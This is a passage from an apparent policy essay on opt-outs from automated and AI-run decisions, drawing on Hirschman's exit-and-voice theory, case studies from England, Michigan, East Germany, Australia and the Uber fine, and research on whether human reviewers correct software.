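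Free and fairly simple opt-outs may attract a wider range of people than expensive, slow or difficult ones. An NHS patient who opts out doesn't have to pay, wait longer or argue with an official. A borrower who would have to wait three weeks for a loan officer needs savings or patience, and both are harder to have on a low income.

Officials and researchers have recently hoped that a public awareness campaign would lower the opt-out rate. *GPDOO numbers* (2026), a note by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, questions this expectation. A campaign might reassure some people who have opted out, but it would also reach the 36% who don't know they can opt out, and some of them would presumably do so.

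### Refusing targeted advertising

In 2010, the American advertising industry introduced AdChoices, an icon people can click to opt out of advertising based on their browsing. Software chooses and prices these advertisements, but it does not decide whether anyone gets a loan or a job.

Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, examined transactions on an exchange where companies buy and sell advertising space. Only 0.23% of the advertisements shown in the United States went to people who had opted out, though large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they worry about online privacy. People who opted out tended to be more technically skilled, and the opt-out rate was higher in wealthier cities. This is better evidence than the English figures that opting out takes skill and resources. The reason is probably that finding and using the opt-out icon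 is harder than it looks. The industry also stored the choice in a cookie, so people who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy deleted the opt-out too.

Advertisers paid about 52% less to reach people who had opted out, but only 0.23% of advertisements went to those people, so the companies involved lost very little overall. The argument that opting out disciplines operators requires enough people to leave for the operator to notice, and hardly anyone did.

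### A setting and a direct question

Until April 2021, iPhone owners who did not want apps to track them for advertising had to find a setting and turn it on, and most never did. Apple then began requiring apps to show a prompt, where users can either allow the app to track their activity across other companies' apps and websites or ask it not to.

Most people then refused tracking. The analytics firm Flurry estimated in the first weeks that only about 4% of American users had allowed it. AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, reported rates several times higher, partly because the firms disagreed about whom to count, but its figures also showed that a majority refused. Few of these people can have changed their minds about privacy that April. Apple had instead changed the default to no tracking and required apps to ask for permission.

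In the interview experiment, applicants assigned to the AI were offered no alternative, and about 5% of their interviews ended because the applicant would not talk to it. Among applicants who could choose, 22% asked for a human. Applicants were assigned to the groups at random, so opinions of AI should have been much the same in both. It seems that most people who would have preferred a human went through with the AI interview when they were not offered a choice.

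The rates in all these cases rise with how directly someone puts the question:

| Setting | What people had to do to refuse | Share who refused | Did AI deal with the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising, United States | Notice an icon and follow it | 0.23% of advertisements | It chose advertisements only |
| AI interview, no choice offered | Break off the call | About 5% | Yes |
| Health records, England | Learn of the opt-out and register | 5.62% | No |
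| Choice of interviewer | Pick a human when booking | 22% | Yes |
| iPhone tracking prompt | Tap one of two answers | A majority | No |

The stakes and the people differ from row to row, so the wording of the question can't explain all of the variation. Still, a 5% refusal rate reflects the operator's form at least as much as its customers. A low rate can result from approval, but also from ignorance, fear, inconvenience, or a belief that the alternative is worse.

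High rates are ambiguous too. Apple's prompt mentions tracking but barely mentions what users might gain from it, and many people probably tapped the safer-sounding answer without much thought. If a lender asked every applicant whether "a machine" or "an experienced loan officer" should decide, plenty would refuse the machine, but their refusals would show very little about the quality of the lender's software. The large majority who chose the AI interviewer were similarly responding partly to the promise of an earlier appointment.

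Defenders of exit could reply that every question needs some wording and some default, and that we don't usually dismiss people's choices for that reason. This seems right when people answer a fair question about something they understand. The reply supports the lender who asks each applicant on the form and offers the same price and waiting time for either answer, but not the operator who never asked.

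### Claimants with one provider

The applicants in the Philippines often applied to several recruitment companies at once, so someone who disliked the AI could wait for a call from another company. A person who claims a state benefit normally deals with one office. Unless that office provides a human alternative, she can avoid the software only by giving up the money.

Some claimants give up, but when a claim closes, the office may not be able to tell whether the claimant found a job, moved abroad or gave up trying to get the software to accept her documents. If the office counts only formal opt-outs, its figures leave out claimants who simply gave up, so it could record an exit rate of zero despite a good deal of hardship.

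A claimant at a government office is worse off than a traveller at an airport, who can't choose a different checkpoint but can refuse the camera. California's opt-out applies only to businesses, so it protects customers, who can often switch to another supplier. Claimants have no other office to turn to, and the opt-out doesn't cover them.

### Exemptions from Denmark's digital post

Since November 2014, Danish authorities have sent official letters to an electronic mailbox called Digital Post, which is compulsory for residents aged 15 and over unless they have an exemption. It shows what happens when a state requires people to use a digital system and exempts only some of them, though it is not a case of AI, because the mailbox delivers messages and makes no decisions.

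Residents apply to their municipality for an exemption. Accepted grounds include a disability, having no computer at home, and difficulty with the language. Well under a tenth of the people covered are exempt, and the authorities write to them on paper. Older people are heavily overrepresented in this group.

A healthy 30-year-old who simply dislikes digital post has no grounds for exemption, so her continued use of the mailbox can't count as agreement. An exemption doesn't show that someone opposes the system either, since an 85-year-old with failing eyesight may think Digital Post is an excellent idea for everyone else. The exemption rate mostly measures how many people can't cope with the system and have proved it.

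People who can't manage digital mail but never applied for an exemption are in the worst position. A message generally counts as delivered once it is in the mailbox, even if the person can't open it, so they may miss a deadline they didn't know about. Applying also takes some knowledge of the system. Paper has become a less dependable alternative because PostNord, the national postal company, stopped delivering letters in Denmark at the end of 2025 and left the work to a private competitor.

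A benefits office that offered caseworkers only to people who could prove they needed one would probably produce the same three groups: people who get an exemption, people who want one but don't qualify, and people who qualify but never ask. A right that requires no reason, like California's, eliminates the second group but not the third.

### Two workers excused from using AI

*The right to not use AI at work* (Nugent, 2026) describes two American workers who won permission in 2026 not to use AI in their jobs because of their beliefs. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, objected to AI on ethical and environmental grounds. She is a Unitarian Universalist, a member of a liberal religious movement without a fixed creed. David Durman, a Humanist, helps researchers at the University of Kentucky apply for grants. He wrote to the university's equal opportunity office in late August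 with the support of the American Humanist Association. The office approved his request on 25 September, and he still performs all his duties.

Durman argued that AI threatens people's livelihoods, harms the environment and takes from human creativity, and that his beliefs require him to take moral responsibility for his actions. He relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate sincere religious beliefs unless this would impose a substantial burden on the business. The federal agency that enforces the law also applies it to some ethical beliefs that don't involve a god. Because both employers agreed, neither case went to court, so neither binds any other employer.

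These are good examples of the exit that Nozick and Kukathas care about, in which people live by their consciences without imposing them on anyone else. Durman's colleagues can keep using AI. Nugent points out that another Humanist might think it wrong not to use a tool that helps people, and one employer could in principle accommodate both.

But many workers could not make such a claim. Someone who thinks the software makes mistakes, or fears that it will replace her, has a practical objection, not a religious or comparable one. Title VII also doesn't cover independent contractors, such as most delivery riders who work through an app, or employers with fewer than 15 staff. A worker whose whole job is checking an AI's output would probably fail too, since excusing her would leave her with nothing to do. Durman and Maus both had skilled jobs that people did without AI until very recently.

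Most importantly, the right they won is a right not to use AI themselves, which doesn't stop an employer from using AI on them. If the University of Kentucky adopted software to rank its administrators for promotion, Durman would need a new argument to object. The warehouse worker whose shifts and bonus depend on a program isn't being asked to use it, and her complaint is about what it does to her.

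### What the pattern supports

The evidence most weakens the argument from consent. In England and at American airports, many people who stayed in did not know they could opt out, and in the interview experiment the number who refused the AI depended on whether anyone offered them an alternative. An operator therefore cannot treat silence as agreement just because people had a right to opt out. The evidence does not count against consent where the operator asks each person a fair question, but nobody has yet published results from a high-stakes AI system that does this.

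Hirschman's prediction about who leaves has weaker support. People who avoided the AI interviewer scored slightly higher on tests, and people who opted out of targeted advertising were more technically skilled, but deprivation doesn't clearly explain who opted out in England. More importantly, high test scores and technical skill don't show that someone tends to complain. Hirschman's argument depends on whether the people who left had previously pressed for reform, and none of these researchers checked that.

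An institution with an opt-out could check whether its critics are more likely to leave by using its own records to compare how often people complained in the year before they opted out with how often the others complained. If those who left had complained five times as often, an opt-out could well remove the critics. If they had complained no more than anyone else, the imaginary office's loss of 48 complaints a month would be a poor guide to what happens in real offices.

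Testing what it means when people don't opt out would require better counts. NHS Digital's *National data opt out open data* gives the number of registered patients in England as well as the number who opted out, with breakdowns by age, gender and how deprived the area is. The counts that California will require from its largest businesses include no comparable total and none of these breakdowns.

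An operator could learn more from an experiment. A lender, for example, could put the opt-out in the account settings for 10,000 randomly chosen applicants and ask another 10,000 directly on the form, with the same price and waiting time for a human decision. If 4% opt out through the settings and 5% when asked, nearly everyone who didn't use the setting was content to let the software decide. If 25% opt out when asked, about 2,100 of the 9,600 applicants who didn't use the setting would have chosen a person if the lender had asked them.

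## Whether leaving weakens protest or strengthens it

Complaints at the imaginary benefits office fell from 100 a month to 52 because the example assumed that people stop complaining once they opt out. Nobody seems to have tested this assumption by counting complaints before and after an institution let people opt out of an AI system. The closest evidence comes from British public services, American schools, East Germany in 1989 and an Australian health database, none of which involved software deciding people's cases. A large fine on Uber concerned automated decisions, but the drivers who prompted it could not opt out.

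### British public services

The political scientists Keith Dowding and Peter John tested Hirschman's theory by surveying the same panel of British residents every year for five years. For the first round, the polling company YouGov approached 9,500 internet users, and 4,067 answered. Dowding and John's *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (2008) analyses those answers, and their book *Exits, Voices and Social Investment* (2012) reports the full results.

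They distinguished three ways to leave a public service: moving to another area, paying for a private provider, and switching to another public provider. They also distinguished three kinds of voice: complaining about a problem of one's own, voting, and joining collective action such as a petition, protest or public meeting.

In their survey, Dowding and John asked people directly what they had complained about and taken part in. Exit was harder to measure, so they asked how likely people were to move house and whether they used private schools or healthcare. To find people who wanted to leave but couldn't afford to, they asked parents who didn't use a private school whether they would choose one if their income rose by £20,000 a year, and counted those who said yes as "locked in".

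Among people who were very likely to move, 63% had voted in local elections, compared with 81% of those who were very unlikely to. Movers tend to be young, and young people vote less, but a gap remained after Dowding and John controlled for age, income and education. This fits Hirschman's theory, since someone about to leave a town has less reason to care who runs it.

The other results fit less well. People who planned to move were no less likely to complain about services. Those planning to move to a different council's area complained slightly more than those planning to move within the same one, and were more likely to have gone to a protest or a public meeting. The council may therefore have been about to lose some of its more vocal residents, as Hirschman feared, but planning to leave had not stopped them from speaking up. People who used private schools or healthcare voted as often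 as everyone else.

Some evidence suggested that people speak up more when they can't leave. About 14.5% of locked-in parents had taken part in at least two kinds of collective action, compared with 10.8% of other parents. But after Dowding and John controlled for other characteristics, being locked in predicted more complaints only for healthcare, not for schools. Dissatisfaction with the council predicted complaints much more strongly. Dowding and John concluded that the effects of exit were real but not large, and that governments should monitor them rather than give up on offering choice.

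Dowding and John's later paper, *Voice and choice in health care in England* (2011), used all five years of data on healthcare. It found that people unhappy with the NHS were more likely both to complain and to plan to go private. Those who couldn't go private tended to complain.

The archive entry for the survey data, *Exit and voice as a means of enhancing service delivery* (2016), argues that exit reduces collective voice but not individual complaints, because collective voice is harder to organise. If this holds for AI-run systems, an opt-out might barely change how many people appeal against decisions about themselves but weaken a campaign to change the formula. An operator that monitored only appeals would then miss the weaker campaign, which is the more serious loss.

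In a review of the 2012 book, Richard Simmons (2012), a lecturer in social policy and not the philosopher who wrote about consent, notes that some readers may question how much the authors infer from small differences. He also points out that the book covers people who switch providers but not people who leave a service altogether. The survey is therefore a better guide to claimants who can choose a caseworker than to those who give up on their benefits.

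### An experiment with a failing surgery

People who can afford private healthcare differ in many ways from people who can't, so a survey can't easily isolate the effect of being able to leave. James and John ran an experiment to isolate it in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (2021). They asked 1,528 adults in the UK to imagine that their doctor's surgery had been outstanding but had got much worse. They told each participant, at random, that there was no other surgery within five miles, one other, or four others.

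Participants then rated how likely they were to complain, alone or together with other patients. The number of alternatives made no detectable difference to either rating. This counts against both Hirschman's worry that alternatives discourage complaints and the view that people complain more when they can threaten to leave. Participants also didn't think their complaints would be more effective when they had alternatives.

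In the second half of the experiment, James and John told some participants that the surgery had acknowledged the decline and promised to improve, and told the others that it hadn't responded. On a scale from 0 to 10, a response raised satisfaction by 3.3 points. Among people who had an alternative, it also lowered the intention to leave by 1.1 points.

The surgery was imaginary, and people who say they would complain often don't. James and John also registered their hypotheses two months after collecting the answers, which weakens the protection against choosing hypotheses to fit the data. This is a small concern for the finding that alternatives made no difference, because researchers who chose hypotheses that way would be unlikely to pick ones that failed.

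The surgery's response had an effect even though it was only a promise, and the same could happen with AI-run systems. An operator that answers complaints about its software with an apology and a plan might keep people from opting out and improve their opinion of the system before it has corrected anything. That would be good for everyone if the operator then fixes the problem, but otherwise it has gained credit it doesn't deserve, as it could by offering a useless opt-out.

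### Parents and school elections in Michigan

Hirschman's example was the parent who takes a child out of a public school and stops fighting to improve it. Michigan has let families choose schools outside their district since 1994. They can also choose charter schools, which are publicly funded but mostly independent of local school boards. By 2021–22, a quarter of the state's public school pupils used one of these options.

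McIlwain, Reckhow and Gordon (2025), in *School Choice and Household Participation in School District Politics*, matched pupil records to voter registrations by address. They studied about 100,000 households in 150 districts that held votes in 2017 and 2019 on school bonds, which pay for buildings and equipment through a local property tax.

| Where the household's children went to school | Average turnout in bond elections | Average turnout in the November 2018 midterm |
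|---|---|---|
| Local district school | 24% | 53% |
| School in another district | 8% | 50% |
| Charter school | 8% | 43% |

Families who chose other schools were more likely to be poor or Black, and both groups vote less in these elections. After controlling for income, race and the number of children, McIlwain and colleagues still found that turnout in the bond elections was 15 percentage points lower among families using another district and 12 points lower among charter school families. In the midterm, which decided state and national offices, the gap was only 2 points.

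The comparison with the midterm is the best part of the study because it tests whether families who chose other schools were simply less interested in politics. The gap in the bond elections hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for each household's midterm turnout. Families who had left still took part in politics but mostly ignored their old school district. Families with one child in a local school and another elsewhere fell in between, with turnout 8 points lower than families whose children all attended local schools.

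The study doesn't prove that leaving caused the low turnout. Some of these families may never have felt much connection to their local schools, which could be why they left. To check, McIlwain and colleagues looked at eight districts that held two bond elections in the period, and at the families there who moved a child out of the local schools between the two votes. Turnout among these families changed by about 2 points less than among families who stayed, but there were only 145 of them, so this could easily be chance. The sample also leaves out Detroit, where a third of the state's charter school households live.

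The local schools might have done worse if more of the families who pay the tax but don't use the buildings had voted, because these families have a reason to vote against the bond. Five of the elections were decided by ten votes or fewer, so even small changes in who votes can decide whether a school gets a new roof.

Parents who leave a school may take their voice to the new one, so the old school no longer benefits from it. In *Institutional Change and Coproduction of Public Services*, Bifulco and Ladd used a national survey of American schools from 1999–2000 and found that charter schools reported more involved parents than similar public schools did. They attribute part of the difference to what the charter schools did, such as encouraging parents more. They also found suggestive evidence that more involved parents were more likely to choose charter schools.

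Even the hope of leaving may discourage protest. NEPC, an American education policy centre, describes a study by Mann and Rogers of parents who could enter a lottery for places at other schools. Even the most committed parents entered every year and did not spend time campaigning for their neighbourhood school. A claimant on a waiting list for a caseworker might similarly put off complaining about the software because she expects to be rid of it soon.

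The Michigan families most resemble people who opt out of an AI-run system and then lose interest in how it treats others. But the comparison probably overstates the danger of losing interest, because a family that changes schools deals with a different institution every day for years, while a claimant who chooses a caseworker still deals with the same benefits office and may have her next claim handled by the software.

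### East Germany in 1989

Hirschman's theory seemed to fit East Germany for most of its history. Millions of people left for West Germany before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and afterwards the government sometimes got rid of dissidents by sending them west. The opposition remained small. In 1989, however, emigration and protest grew together.

Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and tens of thousands left that way. Others crowded into West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw until they were allowed to go. From late September, people in Leipzig demonstrated every Monday, and the crowd exceeded 300,000 by 6 November, three days before the Wall opened.

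Hirschman revised his theory in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993). He had originally held that discontent released through exit (leaving) was no longer available for voice (protest). He now argued that flight and mass demonstrations had together brought down the East German regime, although East Germans had previously experienced them mainly as alternatives.

Leaving is normally a private act, but in 1989 East Germans left in crowds, and those still at home could watch them on West German television. People who had secretly wanted to leave learned how many others felt the same. Those who wanted to stay could see that the government was losing control and that the country might empty out unless it changed. Some of the Leipzig demonstrators chanted that they wanted to leave, and others answered that they were staying, a reply the government found at least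 as alarming.

In *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006), Pfaff similarly argues that the mass departure gave protesters a focal point, a common event that people who had been unhappy separately could respond to. Most theories of protest had predicted that departures would weaken protest, because emigrating was easier than resisting the state.

Pfaff and Kim (2003), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics in Collective Action*, compared East German districts and found that protest rose with emigration up to a point and fell beyond it. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Each departure shows the people who remain that discontent is widespread, but it also removes a friend or colleague who might have persuaded them to march.

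An imaginary town shows how the two effects can produce this pattern. It has 1,000 residents who might protest, and those who stay become more willing to march as more people leave:

| Residents who leave | Residents who stay | Share of those staying who march | Number of marchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 100 | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| 500 | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| 800 | 200 | 40% | 80 |

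When 100 people leave, the march more than triples in size. When 800 leave, those who remain are eight times as willing to march as people were at the start, but there are so few of them that the march is less than half its peak size. In practice, the decline could be steeper, because organisers may be among the first to leave.

A comparison of districts can't fully rule out other differences that could affect both emigration and protest, such as how close districts are to the border or how many young people live there. But the finding helps explain why Hirschman's two accounts of exit could each be right about different places or times.

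East Germany is a poor model for a benefits office in two respects. Its government couldn't survive if people were free to leave for a richer German state next door, whereas a benefits office can easily survive if 40 of its 1,000 claimants choose a caseworker. Also, nobody sees a claimant tick a box on a form, so unless the office publishes the number who opt out, the other 960 won't know about it. The office loses some of its critics, and their leaving doesn't encourage anyone else to speak up.

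### Australia's My Health Record

My Health Record is an Australian database that stores summaries of patients' medical information, such as prescriptions and test results. It doesn't make decisions about patients. In 2018 the government decided to create a record for everyone who did not opt out, which people could do from 16 July.

Critics quickly noticed that the law let the agency running the database release records to the police without a court order. They also objected that the agency would keep cancelled records for decades. Doctors' organisations, privacy campaigners and opposition politicians demanded changes. On 31 July, about two weeks after the opt-out period began, the health minister, Greg Hunt, promised to require a court order and to let people delete their records permanently.

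The Senate set up an inquiry in August, which in October recommended further protections and a twelve-month extension of the opt-out period. Parliament changed the law in November to fulfil Hunt's promises and to ban insurers and employers from using the records. The government extended the deadline only to 31 January 2019. By then about 2.5 million people, roughly one Australian in ten, had opted out.

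The order of events counts against the idea that 2.5 million departures forced the government to change the law. Hunt made his main concessions when the opt-out period had hardly begun. By late October, a little over 1.1 million people had left, so more than half of the departures came after both the concessions and the inquiry's report.

An earlier trial suggests that publicity caused many of the departures. In 2016 the government gave records to about a million people in two regions unless they opted out, and just under 2% did. Two years later, after weeks of hostile news coverage, the national rate was about five times as high. In England, opt-outs surged similarly in 2021, when the health service's plans for patient data became controversial.

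The possibility of mass departures may still have influenced the government, because doctors would have little reason to consult a database that lacked many of their patients. The opt-out period also gave journalists a deadline to report and every Australian a decision to make. If the government had created the records without letting people refuse, the same criticisms might have attracted much less attention. Nobody can check this, because there was no comparable group of Australians who had no opt-out.

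Australia is therefore a clear example of exit and voice growing together. The people who stayed also benefited, because the new protections applied to every record. An opt-out from an AI-run system could have the same effect if the operator introduced it for everyone at once and announced a deadline. But most people will come across such an opt-out one at a time, when they apply for a loan or a flat, and are unlikely to hear about it on the news.

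### Uber's drivers

Uber's drivers had much less opportunity to leave. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 of them to CNIL, France's data protection authority, according to CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026). The case moved to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers.

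The authority found that, without human involvement, Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. This happened between 2018 and 2022 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The software could flag a driver for suspected fraud for taking a detour that raised the fare, or for accepting a trip the driver apparently didn't mean to complete. A blocked driver could no longer earn money through Uber.

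Uber said it would appeal. It told Sterling that the suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a decision to remove someone permanently. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

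These drivers couldn't pressure Uber by threatening to leave, since the software had already stopped them from working. Some could perhaps have driven for another company, but that would not have changed how Uber treated anyone else. They could rely on a law that prohibits many fully automated decisions, an organisation willing to represent them, and an authority able to impose fines. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group, also helped drivers get the data they needed to find out how the software had affected them.

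Organised voice was slow, however. The fine came six years after the complaint, and a driver who couldn't pay the rent in 2020 needed help much sooner. The drivers don't receive the money, although PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for compensation. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 over other breaches, and PPC Land reports that Uber is still contesting both.

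The Uber case is the only one here in which people protested against automated decisions with serious effects. It shows that people can challenge an AI-run system effectively without a way to opt out, but not that they complained because they had no opt-out. Many other workers have lost income because of software and never found an organisation to represent them, so a case that ended in one of the largest fines yet issued under the GDPR is weak evidence of how often such workers speak up.

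The Uber case also doesn't show what effect an opt-out would have had. Suppose Uber had let drivers ask in advance for a person to decide any suspension. Drivers who knew their rights might have used this option, kept working and never contacted the Ligue. Or the 170 drivers who complained might have done so anyway, since many drivers would have learned about the option only after the software had blocked them. Both seem plausible, and the outcome would probably have depended on how well Uber publicised the option.

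### How to measure the effect of an AI opt-out

A benefits authority with 20 local offices could measure how an opt-out affects complaints by introducing it at ten randomly chosen offices in January and at the other ten in July. Until July, the offices without an opt-out would show how complaints change for other reasons, such as a new benefit rule or a story in the news.

Suppose each office received 100 complaints a month about the software before January. By June, the offices with an opt-out receive 70 and the others 90. Complaints fell by 10 without an opt-out, so the opt-out presumably accounts for 20 of the 30-complaint drop in the offices that had one.

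That figure alone wouldn't show whether the opt-out had weakened the pressure for reform. Complaints might have fallen because managers noticed the opt-outs and corrected a fault. The authority would also need to check a sample of the software's decisions at both groups of offices. If the error rate had dropped from 8% to 4% where people could opt out and stayed at 8% elsewhere, exit had helped the people who stayed. If it was still 8% everywhere, the offices with an opt-out were receiving fewer complaints about a problem that was just as bad. The comparison would work only if each office could correct its own software, because a repair to a shared program would change the results everywhere.

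The authority should count collective action separately, given what Dowding and John found. Twenty missing appeals might matter less than one missing campaign by a claimants' association. Six months may also be too short, because campaigns take time to organise, and claimants may need to see several wrong decisions before they suspect the formula is at fault.

### When exit helps and when it drains

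Exit is most likely to strengthen protest when the people who remain can see others leaving and the institution needs the people who are leaving. Both were true in East Germany, and to some extent in Australia. It is most likely to weaken protest when people leave one at a time for an alternative that suits them and then have no stake in what they left. The Michigan families come closest to this.

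Most opt-outs from AI-run systems will probably look more like Michigan, because people will opt out alone, usually through a form, and few operators will depend on the small number who do. But the Michigan gap appeared in low-profile elections about schools those families no longer used, and the British results suggest that the ability to leave has only a modest effect on whether people complain. An opt-out therefore won't necessarily silence a system's critics, and a regulator who withheld one to keep them vocal would certainly burden people in order to prevent a loss of criticism that might not happen.

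Opting out threatens collective protest more than individual complaints. Someone with a wrong payment has a reason to dispute it whether or not other people have left, but a campaign needs organisers, and losing them weakens it more than losing other people. An outside organisation can make up for some of this loss. The Ligue could pursue Uber for years without depending on any one driver to stay angry or stay on the platform. A claimants' association could do the same with a benefits office if it accepted both people who use the software and people who have opted out, because members who had switched to a caseworker could help bring a complaint for those who hadn't.

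## Whether the human alternative is any good

A claimant who switches from benefits software to a caseworker gains little if the caseworker copies the software's answer, takes three months to reply, or makes more mistakes than the software. If she expects any of these, her decision to stay with the software is weak evidence that she accepts it.

Human decisions can be better or worse than automated ones, as two American cases in *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) illustrate. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city dropped it in 2018 under pressure from residents, and the people who took over found defective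 pipes far less often.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. The agency later reviewed the accusations and found that about 85% of the roughly 40,000 made by the program alone were wrong. Staff had played some part in roughly 22,600 others, and 44% of those were still wrong. The staff may have stopped many false accusations, though the two sets of cases may also have differed in other ways.

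Experiments can separate the effect of the software from differences between cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations. When they worked without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Nobody's job depended on their choices, so they may have been less careful than a recruiter would be.

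*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave participants a criminal defendant's file with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score took it as their starting point and stayed close to it. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The book adds that a person whose approval is required in every case tends to give it without much scrutiny when there are too many cases.

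But people don't always defer. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial in a Wisconsin court, in which a judge saw a risk score in some cases but not in others. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them less accurate.

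De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made some of the displayed risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could draw on the caller's account and other records, which probably explains why they did better than participants who had little information besides the AI's recommendation.

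Reviewers therefore seem to correct software when they have information of their own and the time to use it. Laws often require a reviewer without ensuring that the reviewer has either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green also thinks these policies make faulty systems look legitimate, which is very close to the charge of laundering. But all of these studies concern people who check or use a machine's output. A caseworker who never sees that output might do better or worse.

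### A reviewer who sees the score first

Suppose a borrower opts out of automated lending, but the loan officer who takes over the application first sees a screen that reads "High risk: refuse". The officer will probably ask whether anything in the file is striking enough to contradict the screen, instead of asking whether the borrower is likely to repay.

The employee reviewing a loan refusal also has a reason to agree with the software. If she overrules it and the borrower defaults, her manager can ask why she ignored a warning, but nobody will find out if she confirms the refusal of someone who would have repaid. Having the power to overrule a computer doesn't remove this pressure. The 2022 White House blueprint describes a patient who couldn't get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her records with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the error, her doctors were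 afraid to override the system.

In an invented example, a lender's software refuses 200 people, 40 of them wrongly. An officer who examines every file without seeing the software's answer finds 30 of the 40 mistakes. An equally capable officer who sees the answer first confirms it automatically in 180 files and examines only the other 20. If the mistakes are spread evenly, four of those 20 files contain one, and she finds three, though she could say as truthfully as the first officer that a person had looked at all 200 applications.

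An officer who starts from the software's score could still meet California's definition of human involvement. It would be better for her to record her own decision before she sees the score. If the two differ, a colleague can investigate why and may find a fault in the software or in the officer's reasoning. When software only gathers information, as the AI interviewer did in the Philippines, the person deciding has no score or recommendation to copy.

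If someone has opted out, though, it may be wrong to show the officer the score even late in the process. The person asked for a decision made without the software, and doesn't get one if the officer changes the decision after seeing the score.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

Governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. Huq, a legal scholar at the University of Chicago, argues that this is the wrong right to endorse. He writes mainly about governments that use machine learning to hand out benefits or penalties.

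Huq first asks what the right could mean. People choose the data, design the model and adjust it, so hardly any decision is free of human involvement. The right must therefore require a human judgement at a specific point, after the software has classified a particular person. Huq looks for a reason to insist on that judgement and finds none that would justify a general right.

Accuracy doesn't supply one, because he thinks machine learning will often make fewer mistakes overall on tasks that both humans and machines can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that relying on software instead of judges could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. The Wisconsin trial points the other way, so accuracy has to be checked for each tool and each court.

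Another objection to software is that it judges people by what is true of others like them. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain what this objection gets right. In the example, your laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. While you are out, you infer that the screen is blue, and a friend who walks past concludes the same from looking at it. If you are both wrong, you were just unlucky, but your friend may have a problem with her eyesight, because her evidence was supposed to depend on the screen's actual color.

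That kind of evidence matters when a court punishes someone for a past act, because a punishment that doesn't depend on what people did can't deter them. But Huq points out that governments mostly use machine learning to predict, and that human officials generalise about people too.

He takes the imbalance of power between institutions and individuals more seriously, but thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals could correct it by each demanding a human decision. He would also rather use frequent audits to catch careless reviewers than rely on the people affected to do it. In 2020 he saw no strong evidence that people defer too much to machine learning in particular. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues now provides some evidence that they do, which strengthens the case for audits and weakens the case for relying on a human reviewer.

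Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual performance standards in its field. Courts could enforce the right, though he leaves much of its content for later work. He would keep software out of decisions that need ethical judgement or for which there is too little data.

This right would help the 960 people who stayed with the imaginary benefits software more than an opt-out would, because the office would have to correct how it treats four-weekly pay. But even good software makes mistakes. If it gets 2% of 100,000 decisions wrong, 2,000 people need someone who can correct their cases, and the software's high overall accuracy doesn't help them. They may also find it hard to prove that a formula they can't inspect is badly calibrated.

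### Lobel's automation rights

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that where AI outperforms human decision-makers, people should have a right to demand it and institutions should have a duty to use it. She also argues that the law should prohibit human intervention in some circumstances.

Her main complaint is that lawmakers hold machines to a standard they don't apply to people. They ask whether software is biased or hard to explain, but seldom whether the official it would replace is worse. Lobel would compare the two on six points:

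- how well each achieves the agreed goal
- how many people each can serve
- how easily anyone can explain its decisions
- how easily anyone can trace its failures
- how likely each is to improve
- who is liable when it goes wrong

Aviation already has the kind of rule Lobel wants. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control, so pilots hand control to the autopilot where a small error would be most dangerous. Lobel also supports the California governor's vetoes, in 2023 and 2024, of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. She thinks a person who can take the wheel might make the truck less safe.

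The comparison is a useful check on the assumption that a caseworker must be better than a program. An earlier American rule let federal agencies refuse an opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair. But the aviation example is a poor guide to benefits and loans. Pilots and passengers agree on what counts as a safe flight, and a collision is hard to miss. A lender may never learn that it refused someone who would have repaid, so it can't easily show that its software outperforms its staff.

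Lobel also opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision, because disclosure may feed irrational distrust. She cites experiments in which patients were willing to accept worse care to have a human decide, but some of them may have understood the trade-off and preferred the human anyway. Without disclosure, an opt-out would also be almost useless, because people can't refuse software they don't know is involved.

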